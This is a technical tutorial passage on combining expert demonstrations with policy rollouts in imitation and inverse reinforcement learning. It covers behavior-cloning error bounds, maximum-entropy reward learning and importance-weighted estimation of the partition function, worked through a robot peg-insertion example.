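# Combining demonstrations with policy rollouts in imitation and reward learning

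## Demonstrations, rollouts and learned rewards

In imitation learning, a system learns a task from examples of an expert doing it. The main alternative for tasks that unfold over many steps is reinforcement learning, in which an engineer writes down a numerical reward and the system tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more of it. For many physical tasks, the reward is hard to write. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) tried to write one by hand for a robot that places plates in a dish rack, but the robot learned a fast, overly aggressive motion and cracked a plate. Learning from examples avoids the need to write a reward by hand, but the examples are usually few, and they show only what a competent expert does. A less competent learner soon gets into situations that the expert never met. It can fill part of the gap by acting on its own and recording what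 happens. Methods that combine expert examples with the learner's own recordings differ a good deal in how they use each.

### A robot arm and a peg

In one of the simulated tasks in *Guided Cost Learning*, a robot arm with seven joints has to push a peg into a hole 0.1 m deep. The *state* $s_t$ describes the arm and the peg at time step $t$ with 26 numbers: the seven joint angles, the 3D positions of two points on the peg, and the velocities of all of these. The *action* $a_t$ sets the torque of each of the seven motors. The arm acts 20 times a second for five seconds, so the *horizon* $T$, the number of steps in one attempt, is 100. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *dynamics* of the environment (in this task, mostly the physics of the peg touching the table) determine the next state after each action.

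A *trajectory* $\tau$ is the full record of states and actions from one attempt. A trajectory from the expert is a *demonstration*, and one from the learner's own policy is a *rollout*. The expert doesn't have to be a person. For the peg task, Finn and colleagues took 20 demonstrations from a policy they had trained on a known cost function, and they varied the hole's position within a 10 cm by 10 cm square.

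A reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a score to each step, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those scores:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less; over a short fixed horizon it is commonly set to 1. Papers from control engineering use a cost, which is the negative of a reward. The known cost in the peg task was $wd^2 + v\log(d^2+\alpha)$, where $d$ is the peg's distance from its target and $w$, $v$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The task needed the logarithm because squared distance alone becomes nearly flat close to the target, where precision matters most.

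The last definition is the one that mixing data depends on. The *state-action distribution* of a policy is the frequency with which the policy visits each pair of state and action when it runs:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

This distribution, which is a density when states and torques are continuous, depends on both the policy and the physics. A policy that presses the peg down a centimetre to the left of the hole will spend much of its five seconds in states that a good policy never enters. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe imitation in general as an attempt to match the learner's distribution to the expert's.

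Twenty demonstrations of 100 steps each contain 2,000 state-action pairs. Halving each of the 26 state dimensions would divide the state space into about 67 million cells, of which the demonstrations could reach at most 2,000. They don't need to reach most of the cells, because the joint angles largely determine the peg's position and most of the remaining cells are irrelevant to the task. *Coverage* therefore means the extent to which a data set contains the states and actions that matter for the policy in question, and 20 demonstrations may or may not provide it.

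### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

*Behavior cloning* applies supervised learning to the demonstrations, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. The learner adjusts its policy to maximize the sum of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the 2,000 pairs, which requires no reward and no further contact with the environment. When the policy runs, however, its own actions affect which states it reaches. A small error in torque moves the peg slightly off the expert's path. The policy has few examples there, so its next error is likely to be larger, and dozens of steps later the arm may be in a position that no demonstration contains. The standard name for this mismatch between the distributions of states in training and deployment is covariate shift (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

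*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain the expert's behavior and then trains a policy on that reward. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may have learned to turn right at a particular junction, but it has little basis for choosing a turn at a junction the expert never visited. A reward that favors fast roads with few stop signs applies anywhere on the map. For the peg, the equivalent would be a reward for bringing the tip closer to the hole, wherever the hole is. However, many rewards explain the same behavior, so any method of this kind needs an extra rule for choosing among them. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

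### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule that much later work builds on. Their data were the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route with a list of features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and they required the model's average feature counts to match those of the drivers. Many probability distributions over routes pass that test. They took the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread one, so that the model would hold no preference among routes beyond what the matching forces on it. That distribution has a simple form:

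$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(R_\theta(\tau'))$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the reward's adjustable parameters. The *partition function* $Z$ is the sum of the exponentiated return over every trajectory that the dynamics allow (an integral when states are continuous), and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is a distribution over trajectories, and the fitting procedure returns a single reward, so Gammelli and colleagues speak loosely when they at one point call the result a distribution over reward functions.

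Under this model, trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. A clumsy insertion is unlikely but not impossible, so the model can accommodate an imperfect expert. The model also assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues consider three routes from A to B with the same return, and their model gives each a probability of one third. A rival model that applies the exponential rule separately at each junction gives one route a half and the other two a quarter each, purely because of where the roads fork.

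The formula is exact when each action leads to only one next state. If outcomes are partly random, the probability of a trajectory must also include the probability of each transition. To keep the calculation manageable, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that this randomness has only a limited effect on behavior. A later variant, maximum causal entropy, drops that assumption by conditioning each choice only on what has already happened. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of the problem.

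### Why Z needs trajectories the expert did not take

To fit the reward, the learner looks for the $\theta$ that makes the $N$ demonstrations most probable. Taking logarithms gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_\theta(\tau_i) \;-\; \log Z(\theta)$$

The first term is the average return of the demonstrations, which the learner can compute from the demonstrations alone. With only this term, the learner could raise the reward of every trajectory without limit. The second term prevents this by penalizing the return that the reward function gives to other trajectories.

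Suppose the arm can do only three things: insert the peg, jam it against the rim, or hover above the table. The expert inserts it. One candidate reward gives insertion a return of 2 and the other two outcomes 0. Then $Z = e^2 + 1 + 1 \approx 9.4$, and the model gives insertion a probability of 79%. A second candidate gives all three outcomes a return of 2, so insertion has a probability of one third. The demonstration's return is 2 under both candidates, so that return can't distinguish them. The candidates differ only in the returns they give to jamming and hovering, which the expert never did. Those returns affect the probability of insertion through $Z$, so how well a reward explains the expert's choice depends on the returns it gives to the alternatives.

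For the taxi routes, Ziebart and colleagues could compute what they needed by dynamic programming, which works backward from the destination and so avoids listing every route. Their road network had over 300,000 segments, but it was finite and they had the map. In the peg task, the states and torques are continuous, and the learner doesn't know the contact forces. Even with only two torque settings per motor, 100 steps would allow $2^{700}$ action sequences, a number with 211 digits. Learners therefore estimate $Z$ from a limited set of trajectories, the *background samples*, and give each an *importance weight* to correct for how likely the sampling procedure was to produce it. Rollouts are a natural source of these samples because running the arm in the real environment doesn't require a written model of the physics. Finn and colleagues called estimating $Z$ the main computational challenge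 of the method in 2016, and *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats that judgment.

### Bias, variance and missing coverage

*Bias* is error that remains no matter how much data the learner collects. If half the background samples are demonstrations but the learner weights every sample as though its own policy had produced it, the estimate of $Z$ converges to the wrong value.

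*Variance* is the scatter between estimates from different samples of the same size. Two batches of five rollouts can give very different estimates of $Z$ if only one happens to include a near-insertion. More rollouts reduce the variance.

*Missing coverage* is the absence of relevant states or actions from the data. If no trajectory contains a peg wedged at an angle in the hole, reweighting the data can't show what reward that state should get. Fixing this requires data from another source or from a policy that visits different states.

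Variance, bias and poor coverage are easy to confuse in practice. If one rollout in a thousand inserts the peg, and those rare insertions account for most of $Z$, a batch of 20 rollouts will contain no insertion about 98% of the time. Nearly all batches will then give similar estimates of $Z$ that are far too low. This error is technically variance, since the average over a vast number of batches is correct, but to an engineer with three batches it looks like a stable estimate. The cause is poor coverage. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) identify this failure in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. They add demonstrations to the background samples to repair it, since demonstrations have high returns under a well-fitted reward. However, correct weights require the probability with which the expert would have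 produced each trajectory. That probability is unknown, and a poor guess at it introduces bias.

### Three uses of mixed data

Papers that combine demonstrations with rollouts do at least three different things under similar descriptions.

A learner fitting a reward can use rollouts as background samples, as guided cost learning does. These rollouts are unlabeled examples of what else the robot arm could have done, and the learner uses them to estimate the partition function $Z$. This requires *environment access*, meaning the ability to run the policy on the robot or in a simulator. The expert is not needed after the demonstrations are recorded.

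Rollouts can also supply states for the expert to label. The learner runs its policy and records the states it reaches, and the expert then labels each state with the action to take. These labels replace the learner's own actions as training targets. DAgger is the best-known procedure of this type. It enlarges the supervised data set without using a reward or a partition function. It requires access to the environment and an expert who can answer queries, and the expert can be harder to arrange. In the peg simulation, the expert was a trained policy, which can be queried as often as needed. In Finn, Levine and Abbeel's dish and pouring tasks, people gave the demonstrations by guiding the robot's arm by hand, and they would probably struggle to specify the right seven torques for an arm already stuck against the rack.

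The third use adds demonstrations to the training data of a policy learner that already has a reward. An arm that starts with random torques will almost never insert the peg, so a reward given only for insertion leaves it almost nothing to learn from. Demonstrations give it examples of behavior that leads to the reward. Sun and van der Schaar call this setting *learning from demonstrations* and list AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, as an example. It requires environment access and a reward, but not an expert who can be queried during training. The reward may be written by an engineer or learned in an earlier stage.

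| Method | Role of the added data | Environment access | Expert on call | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, for comparison | None added | No | No | Not used |
| Rollouts as background samples | Estimate $Z$ | Yes | No | Learned |
| Rollouts as states to label | New supervised examples | Yes | Yes | Not used |
| Demonstrations in the policy learner's data | Guide exploration | Yes | No | Needed beforehand |

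"Environment access" can require very different resources. Rollouts of the simulated peg take computing time. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that each attempt on hardware takes time, equipment and often a person to reset the scene, and that a failed attempt may break something.

One system can combine several of these uses. Guided cost learning uses the same rollouts to estimate the reward and update the policy, and it can also initialize the policy from a controller fitted to the demonstrations. Distinguishing these uses still helps when diagnosing a failure, because errors in each have different effects. Bad weights on the background samples distort the reward and any policy later trained on it. Bad expert labels teach the policy wrong actions directly. A poorly chosen proportion of demonstrations in the policy learner's data can slow learning or bias the policy,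 but it doesn't change a reward fixed in advance, so the engineer can retrain the policy on the same reward.

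## Judging whether the demonstrations are enough

An engineer can train a policy by cloning a set of demonstrations, without collecting any rollouts. Since rollouts take extra time and effort, it makes sense to check first whether the cloned policy needs them. That depends on how much of the task the demonstrations cover and on what happens when the policy leaves the part they cover.

### Counting what nobody demonstrated

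Suppose a task can start in any of 1,000 equally likely states and each demonstration starts in a random one. The chance that a particular state is missing from $N$ demonstrations is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-N/1000},$$

which is also the expected share of start states with no demonstration. With 200 demonstrations the share is about 82%. With 1,000 it is still 37%, because many demonstrations repeat a start state that the data already contain. It takes 5,000 to bring it down to 0.7%.

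The *missing mass* is the probability that the next attempt begins in an unseen state. Equal state probabilities are a fairly favorable case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses a distribution in which one state is common and nearly all the others have probability $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 states and 5,000 demonstrations, the rare states together account for about 20% of starts, and the missing mass is about 7%, ten times the figure for equal probabilities. Driving is probably closer to this case, since most miles are ordinary and there are many unusual situations, each of them rare.

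The peg demonstrations contain only 2,000 states from a 26-dimensional space, and these are less varied than 2,000 independent states would be. Consecutive states are a twentieth of a second apart and nearly identical, and Finn and colleagues generated the 20 demonstrations from only 16 starting conditions. If the 16 hole positions were spread evenly over the 10 cm square, each would have to represent a 2.5 cm square.

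Counting exact states is also too strict. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in a large state space a learner may almost never meet the same state twice. A policy stored as a lookup table would then almost never have an entry for the current state, however many demonstrations it had. A neural network gives similar torques in similar states, so it only needs a demonstration from a state that is close enough.

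The theory expresses this through the number of policies the learner has to choose among. A table with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions can hold $|A|^{|S|}$ different policies, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of that number, $|S| \log |A|$. For a policy that computes its action probabilities from $d$ adjustable weights in a log-linear formula, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the error shrinks roughly as $d/N$, regardless of the number of states. A policy with 200 weights therefore needs about as many demonstrations whether its inputs can take a thousand values or a billion.

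This only helps if the formula has the right form for the task. While the arm moves through free air, the correct torque changes gradually with position, so interpolating between demonstrations works. At the rim of the hole, the correct torque can change completely within a millimetre, so a nearby demonstration may be a bad guide. Finn and colleagues suspected a similar coverage problem when a cost function learned once on their hardest tasks often transferred poorly to a new instance of the task. They proposed that the demonstrations covered only a small part of the ways the task can vary.

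### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action in 1% of steps, independently each time. The chance that it completes a 100-step run without error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so nearly two runs out of three contain at least one mistake.

How much this matters depends on whether the policy can recover. In the worst case it can't, and it earns nothing from the first mistake onward. Let the reward be 1 for every correct step, let $\epsilon$ be the error rate and $T$ the horizon. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected loss is

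$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \min(T,\ \epsilon T^2).$$

At a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the policy loses about 37 of the 100 available points. At 0.1% it loses about 4.9. Doubling the task's length raises the loss at 0.1% to 18.8, almost four times as much, because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more points to lose after it.

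Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that this is a general bound for behavior cloning. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy, $\pi_E$ for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the learner. Then

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \min(T,\ \epsilon T^2).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. Errors in the expert's states can bound the learner's performance in its own because, until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would have done and so stays in the expert's states. The chance of any mistake in $T$ steps is therefore at most $\epsilon T$, and a mistake can lose at most $T$ points.

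The bound assumes a deterministic expert, so that each state has one right action, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The error rate must be measured on expert states that weren't used in training, because the rate on the training data can be much lower. The bound doesn't assume that the clone can recover from mistakes, so it is pessimistic for many tasks. For example, a car that drifts a little and steers back loses almost nothing. However, even if the expert could easily recover, the clone may not, because it has no examples from the states it would have to recover from.

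### The limit for finite state spaces

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given. It doesn't establish how low $N$ demonstrations can push that rate, or whether a better algorithm could avoid the factor of $T^2$. Their example of quadratic loss doesn't settle this because, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, behavior cloning solves that example perfectly after a single demonstration.

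Rajaraman and colleagues answer both questions for finite state spaces. Their learner keeps a separate table for each time step, and it copies the expert wherever the data contain an example. It can then go wrong only in a state that no demonstration visited at that step. The missing mass at each step is on average at most $\tfrac{4}{9}|S|/N$. Putting this in place of $\epsilon$ gives an expected loss of order

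$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}.$$

With 1,000 states and 100 steps, it takes about 440,000 demonstrations to guarantee an expected loss of no more than 10 points out of 100.

They also construct a task in which no algorithm does better by more than a constant factor. In every state, the expert's action draws the next state from the skewed distribution described above, with its many rare states. Any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. A learner that arrives in an unseen state has to guess which action is right, and if it guesses wrong, it gets no reward for the rest of the run. Even a learner that can query the expert during its own attempts gains nothing, because leaving the expert's path leads only to the dead end.

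The learner can do better if it knows the dynamics. For a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm whose loss is of order $|S|\,T^{3/2}/N$, which for 100 steps is better by a factor of about ten, ignoring constants. The algorithm splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. For the remaining states, it uses the second half to estimate how often the expert visits each state and takes each action after reaching a state missing from the first half. It then uses the known dynamics to choose actions that make its own visits match those frequencies. They also prove that no algorithm can get below order $|S|\,T/N$ in this setting. Rollouts give a learner only partial and noisy knowledge of the dynamics, but the result shows that information about the environment can reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

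### When the horizon penalty disappears

Foster and colleagues arrived at what looks like the opposite conclusion. They analyze behavior cloning with the *log loss*, which is the sum of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the demonstrated steps and the standard choice in practice. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the learner can represent and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible total reward. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

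$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8 R_{\max}\, \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The horizon $T$ doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the loss below a tenth of $R_{\max}$, whether the task lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

A simplified version of the argument shows why the horizon drops out. Suppose every policy in $\Pi$ is deterministic, and consider one that disagrees with the expert at some point in 1% of trajectories. It will match all of 500 demonstrations with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, regardless of how long the trajectories are. A policy that matches every demonstration is therefore likely to disagree with the expert in very few trajectories, and it loses at most $R_{\max}$ in reward on each of those. For policies that output probabilities, minimizing the log loss finds the policy that makes the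 demonstrated trajectories most likely as wholes, and Foster and colleagues extend the argument to that case.

The older calculation multiplies the error rate per step by $T$ to get the chance of an error anywhere in the run. This can greatly overestimate that chance when the same policy is used at every step. If a wrong policy makes errors in only a few trajectories, most runs are free of them, and if it makes errors in many, the demonstrations soon reveal that it is wrong.

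However, two conditions must hold to keep the loss from growing with the horizon. First, the total reward must have a ceiling that doesn't rise with the horizon, as when the learner earns one point for inserting the peg and nothing otherwise. If each step can earn up to a point, then $R_{\max} = T$ and the loss grows linearly. Second, the number of candidate policies must not grow with the horizon. It doesn't if a single network acts at every step, which Foster and colleagues call parameter sharing. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, with $|\Pi_t|$ candidates for each, then $\log|\Pi|$ is $T$ times as large.

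| Order of the loss, deterministic expert | Total reward capped at $R_{\max}$ | Up to 1 point per step |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all steps | $R_{\max} \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / N$ | $T \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / N$ |
| A separate policy for each step | $R_{\max}\, T \log\lvert\Pi_t\rvert / N$ | $T^2 \log\lvert\Pi_t\rvert / N$ |

The results of Rajaraman and colleagues belong in the bottom right cell. Their learner uses a separate table for each step, so an example from step 3 doesn't help it choose an action in the same state at step 4. For a table, $\log|\Pi_t|$ is $|S|\log|A|$, which gives their bound apart from the factor $\log|A|$. So both sets of theorems are correct, and they describe different learners. Nearly all practical systems use the same network at every step, so they belong in the top row if the network can represent the expert.

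Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with experts and imitators that shared an architecture. They normalized the rewards so that the expert's average return was at most 1 at every horizon. In Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, the imitator's shortfall hardly changed with the horizon, and in the Atari game Beamrider it shrank slightly. But on a task of closing brackets in the correct order, the shortfall grew with the length of the sequence. They attribute this growth to longer sequences needing a more complex expert policy. A measure based on the expert network's weights did rise with length, but it is only a proxy for complexity. Still, a longer task is often harder, and the number of candidate policies then has to grow.

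### Experts that vary and learners that are too small

The bound above requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, which people rarely do. For a stochastic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that the loss can fall as slowly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so that halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If each step can earn a point, the worst-case loss is of order $T\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/N}$, and the number of demonstrations needed is again quadratic in the horizon, even with one policy for all steps. Fewer demonstrations can be enough when the expert's variation has little effect on the return, as when a driver picks either of two equally good lanes.

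Failure of realizability is worse, because more data can't repair it. Suppose the best policy in $\Pi$ still disagrees with the expert at a rate $\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$ per step. Foster and colleagues note that the guarantee for cloning with a simple count of errors as the loss then contains a term $R_{\max} T \epsilon_{\text{apx}}$, which doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. This term is a bias, in the sense of the previous section, and it grows with the horizon. For the log loss, they recover a guarantee that doesn't depend on the horizon, but only under a stricter measure of misfit that compares whole trajectories.

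This case is common when a small model learns from a large one. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, ask whether such a learner could represent only the expert's *value function*, the expected return after each action, instead of copying its policy. They prove that demonstrations alone don't generally allow this. Without further assumptions, the number of demonstrations has to grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's policy class. They also show that one family of such methods can fall short of the expert even with unlimited demonstrations. In experiments with 10 demonstrations and an expert network 64 units wide, they tested progressively narrower learners. Their method, which queries the expert in the states the learner visits, gained the most over behavior cloning when the learner was much narrower than the expert.

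### Continuous actions

In all these guarantees, an action either matches the expert's exactly or counts as an error. That makes sense for chess moves or words but not for motor torques, where a policy that outputs 2.3001 instead of the expert's 2.3000 has made an error. By that standard, almost any learned policy is wrong at every step, and $\min(T, \epsilon T^2)$ reduces to $T$, which is no guarantee. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that learners can't achieve small error under the older theory's measures when the expert is deterministic and actions are continuous. They can only aim for a small average distance from the expert's torques, which doesn't give the same protection.

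In their main result, Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems with smooth, *exponentially stable* dynamics, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast, as in a pendulum hanging in thick oil. The system remains stable when the expert controls it, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even so, for any learner that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, the error in execution exceeds the achievable error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. Adding random noise of the same size in every state doesn't help. The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning that uses no new interaction with the environment.

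If the learned policy and the physics together multiply any deviation by 1.1 at each step, a deviation of 0.01 mm grows to about 14 cm after 100 steps. The initial 0.01 mm would hardly affect the squared error on the expert's states.

A learner can destabilize a system that settles down when left alone. In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert, and can't tell from the data which one is real. Each expert's corrections stabilize its own system and destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation of the expert. A learner that imitates well has to commit to some pattern of corrections, and in at least one of the two systems those corrections amplify small errors. In simulations on the hard system, cloning with squared error likewise drifted further and further from the expert. Zero torque and random torque both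 did worse at first, but their errors didn't accumulate, and over time they beat every learned policy.

In the same simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues found that *diffusion policies*, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than plain cloning. *Action chunking*, in which the policy executes four or eight actions before observing the state again, did better still. Robotics researchers usually justify diffusion policies by the need to imitate experts who solve a task in several different ways, but this expert used only one, so the benefit must have another source. Even simple cloning avoids the severe compounding if the expert stabilizes the system and its trajectories are sufficiently spread out. Starting demonstrations from deliberately awkward positions is one way to get such data. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without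 control, like a pole balanced on end, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential compounding in the worst case.

These are worst cases and don't imply that every robot task behaves this way. Foster and colleagues saw no horizon penalty on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. But the theorems do rule out a general guarantee that low error on the expert's states means good behavior on the robot, so an engineer has to run the policy to find out how it behaves on a particular task.

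### Tests to run on a cloned policy

The most informative comparison is between the loss on held-out demonstrations and the *closed-loop* return, which is the return when the policy controls the system itself. The held-out set should consist of whole demonstrations, because a single held-out step would be nearly identical to neighboring steps in the training data. For the peg, all demonstrations from the same hole position should be held out together, because the 20 demonstrations cover only 16 positions and a held-out demonstration could otherwise share its position with one in the training set. The return should record the outcome rather than the motion because, as Gao and colleagues note about grasping, a closed gripper doesn't prove that the robot is holding the cup.

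If the held-out loss is low but the return is poor, the policy imitates well in the states the expert visits but makes mistakes in the states it reaches itself. This pattern usually indicates compounding error, which rollouts address more directly than further demonstrations of the same kind. If the loss is low on the training data but high on held-out demonstrations, the policy has too few examples or too narrow a range of them. If the loss is high on both, the network may be too small, or the expert may act differently in the same situation. A high loss is not a concern when the return is good, since even a perfect imitator has a log loss of 0.69 at a choice where the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise.

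A few runs give only an imprecise estimate of a policy's performance. If a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 56% to 94%. Running the expert from the same start states helps show whether poor results come from a weak policy or an unlucky set of starts.

A second test measures how far the policy strays from the demonstrations. For each state in a rollout, the engineer computes the distance to the nearest demonstrated state, after rescaling the dimensions so that angles and velocities are comparable. The same distance for held-out demonstrations serves as the baseline, since even they differ somewhat from the rest. If the rollouts stay within the baseline for, say, the first 40 steps and then move steadily away before they fail, missing coverage is a likely cause. If they fail while still close to the demonstrations, the cause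 is more likely a policy that fits badly or a situation where tiny differences matter, such as contact with the rim. The measure is crude in 26 dimensions. It gives a millimetre the same weight high above the table and at the edge of the hole, and it will flag a policy that has found a good route absent from the demonstrations.

When start states fall into discrete types and the demonstrations sample them at random, the Good–Turing estimate is a simpler check. It estimates the missing mass as the number of types that appear exactly once, divided by the number of demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations from the 1,000 start states above, about 164 types would appear once, which gives the correct answer of 82%. The engineer can compute this without knowing that there are 1,000 types.

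Finally, the engineer can train on growing subsets of the demonstrations and plot the gap between the expert's return and the policy's, as Foster and colleagues did. It is best to repeat each size with several random subsets, since one unusually good subset can distort the curve. If the gap is 40 points with 50 demonstrations, 20 with 100 and 10 with 200, it is falling as $1/N$, and 400 demonstrations should bring it to about 5. If the gaps are instead 40, 28 and 20, it is falling as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and reaching 5 would take about 3,200 demonstrations.

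A curve that levels off well below the expert's performance is harder to interpret, because either a network that is too small or demonstrations that all cover similar states can cause it. Training a larger network on the same data tests the first explanation. To test the second, the engineer can record a few new demonstrations starting from states where rollouts failed. If ten of these close more of the gap than the last hundred ordinary demonstrations did, the original data covered too few states.

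## Estimating a reward from demonstrations and rollouts

When a cloned policy fails outside the demonstrated states, a learned reward can guide its actions there. The background samples the learner chooses determine which errors in that reward it can detect.

### The sampled objective

The log-likelihood to maximize is the average return of the demonstrations minus $\log Z$. To estimate $Z$ from samples, the learner turns the sum over trajectories into an average. Let $q(\tau)$ be the probability that the background policy produces trajectory $\tau$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(\tau)$ gives

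$$Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} q(\tau)\,\frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{q(\tau)},$$

which is the average of $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/q(\tau)$ over trajectories drawn from $q$. The learner draws $M$ of them and takes the mean. Substituting this for $Z$ gives the objective of guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues write in terms of costs:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_\theta(\tau_i) \;-\; \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}\right)$$

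The index $i$ runs over demonstrations and $j$ over background samples. If the dynamics are deterministic, $q(\tau_j)$ is the product of the probabilities the policy gave the 100 actions in the rollout. If the dynamics are random, the unknown transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator and cancel.

In the earlier example with three outcomes, inserting the peg has a return of 2, jamming and hovering have returns of 0, and $Z$ is 9.39. Suppose the background policy hovers 50% of the time, jams 40% of the time and inserts the peg 10% of the time. A hovering rollout contributes $1/0.5 = 2$ to the mean, a jam contributes $1/0.4 = 2.5$ and an insertion contributes $e^2/0.1 = 73.9$. The average of these contributions, weighted by those frequencies, is 9.39, which equals $Z$.

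The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this estimate of $Z$ is unbiased as long as $q$ gives every trajectory a positive probability. Its logarithm is still biased, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. In the example, estimates of $\log Z$ from single rollouts average 1.14, while the true value is 2.24. The reward therefore appears to explain the demonstrations better than it does. This error disappears as the batch grows, but the error from trajectories that $q$ never produces remains.

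### How the gradient changes the reward

Let $w_j = \exp(R_\theta(\tau_j))/q(\tau_j)$ be the contribution of background sample $j$. Differentiating the logarithm divides the derivative of the sum by the sum itself, and the derivative of each exponential is the same exponential times the derivative of the return. The result is

$$\nabla_\theta \hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau_i) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\, \nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau_j).$$

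Each step raises the returns of the demonstrations and lowers those of the background samples. The demonstrations have equal weight. The background samples are weighted in proportion to $w_j$, so most of their weight goes to trajectories that have a high return under the current reward but that the policy seldom produces. A rollout with a very low return gets almost no weight, since the model already assigns it a low probability. The demonstrations and the background samples have the same total weight, so adding a constant to every return has no effect.

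In the example with three outcomes, the model gives insertion a probability of 79%. The net push on the return of insertion is $1 - 0.79 = 0.21$, and jamming and hovering each get about $-0.11$. If the return of insertion rises to 5, its probability rises to 98.7% and the push falls to 0.013. The fit stops improving when the weighted background matches the demonstrations. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, this condition is the feature-matching requirement of Ziebart and colleagues.

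The exact gradient has the same form, but its second term is an average under the maximum-entropy optimal policy for the current reward. Gleave and Toyer point out that a learner could retrain that policy after every change to the reward, but this would take an extreme amount of computation. With importance weights, the learner can use rollouts from a different policy.

### An example with 1,000 trajectories

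Suppose the arm has only 1,000 possible trajectories, in three groups. Group A contains 10 clean insertions, group B contains 10 trajectories in which the arm rams the peg into the table a few millimetres from the hole, and group C contains 980 in which the arm waves about above the table. All the demonstrations come from group A, and the learner's early policy produces only trajectories from group C. Neither the expert nor the early policy produces any from group B.

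To keep the arithmetic simple, every trajectory in a group has the same return. Let $g$ be the return of A minus that of C, and $h$ the return of B minus that of C. The exact log-likelihood of a demonstration is then

$$g - \log\left(10e^{g} + 10e^{h} + 980\right).$$

The three terms in the brackets are the contributions of A, B and C to $Z$. If the background never includes a group, the estimate omits that group's term, however many samples the learner draws.

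| Background | Estimated log-likelihood | Value at $g = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| A only | $-\log 10$ | $-2.30$ |
| C only | $g - \log 980$ | $-1.89$ |
| A and C | $g - \log(10e^{g} + 980)$ | $-2.81$ |
| All groups, $h = 5$ | $g - \log(10e^{g} + 10e^{h} + 980)$ | $-3.28$ |
| All groups, $h = 0$ | $g - \log(10e^{g} + 990)$ | $-2.81$ |

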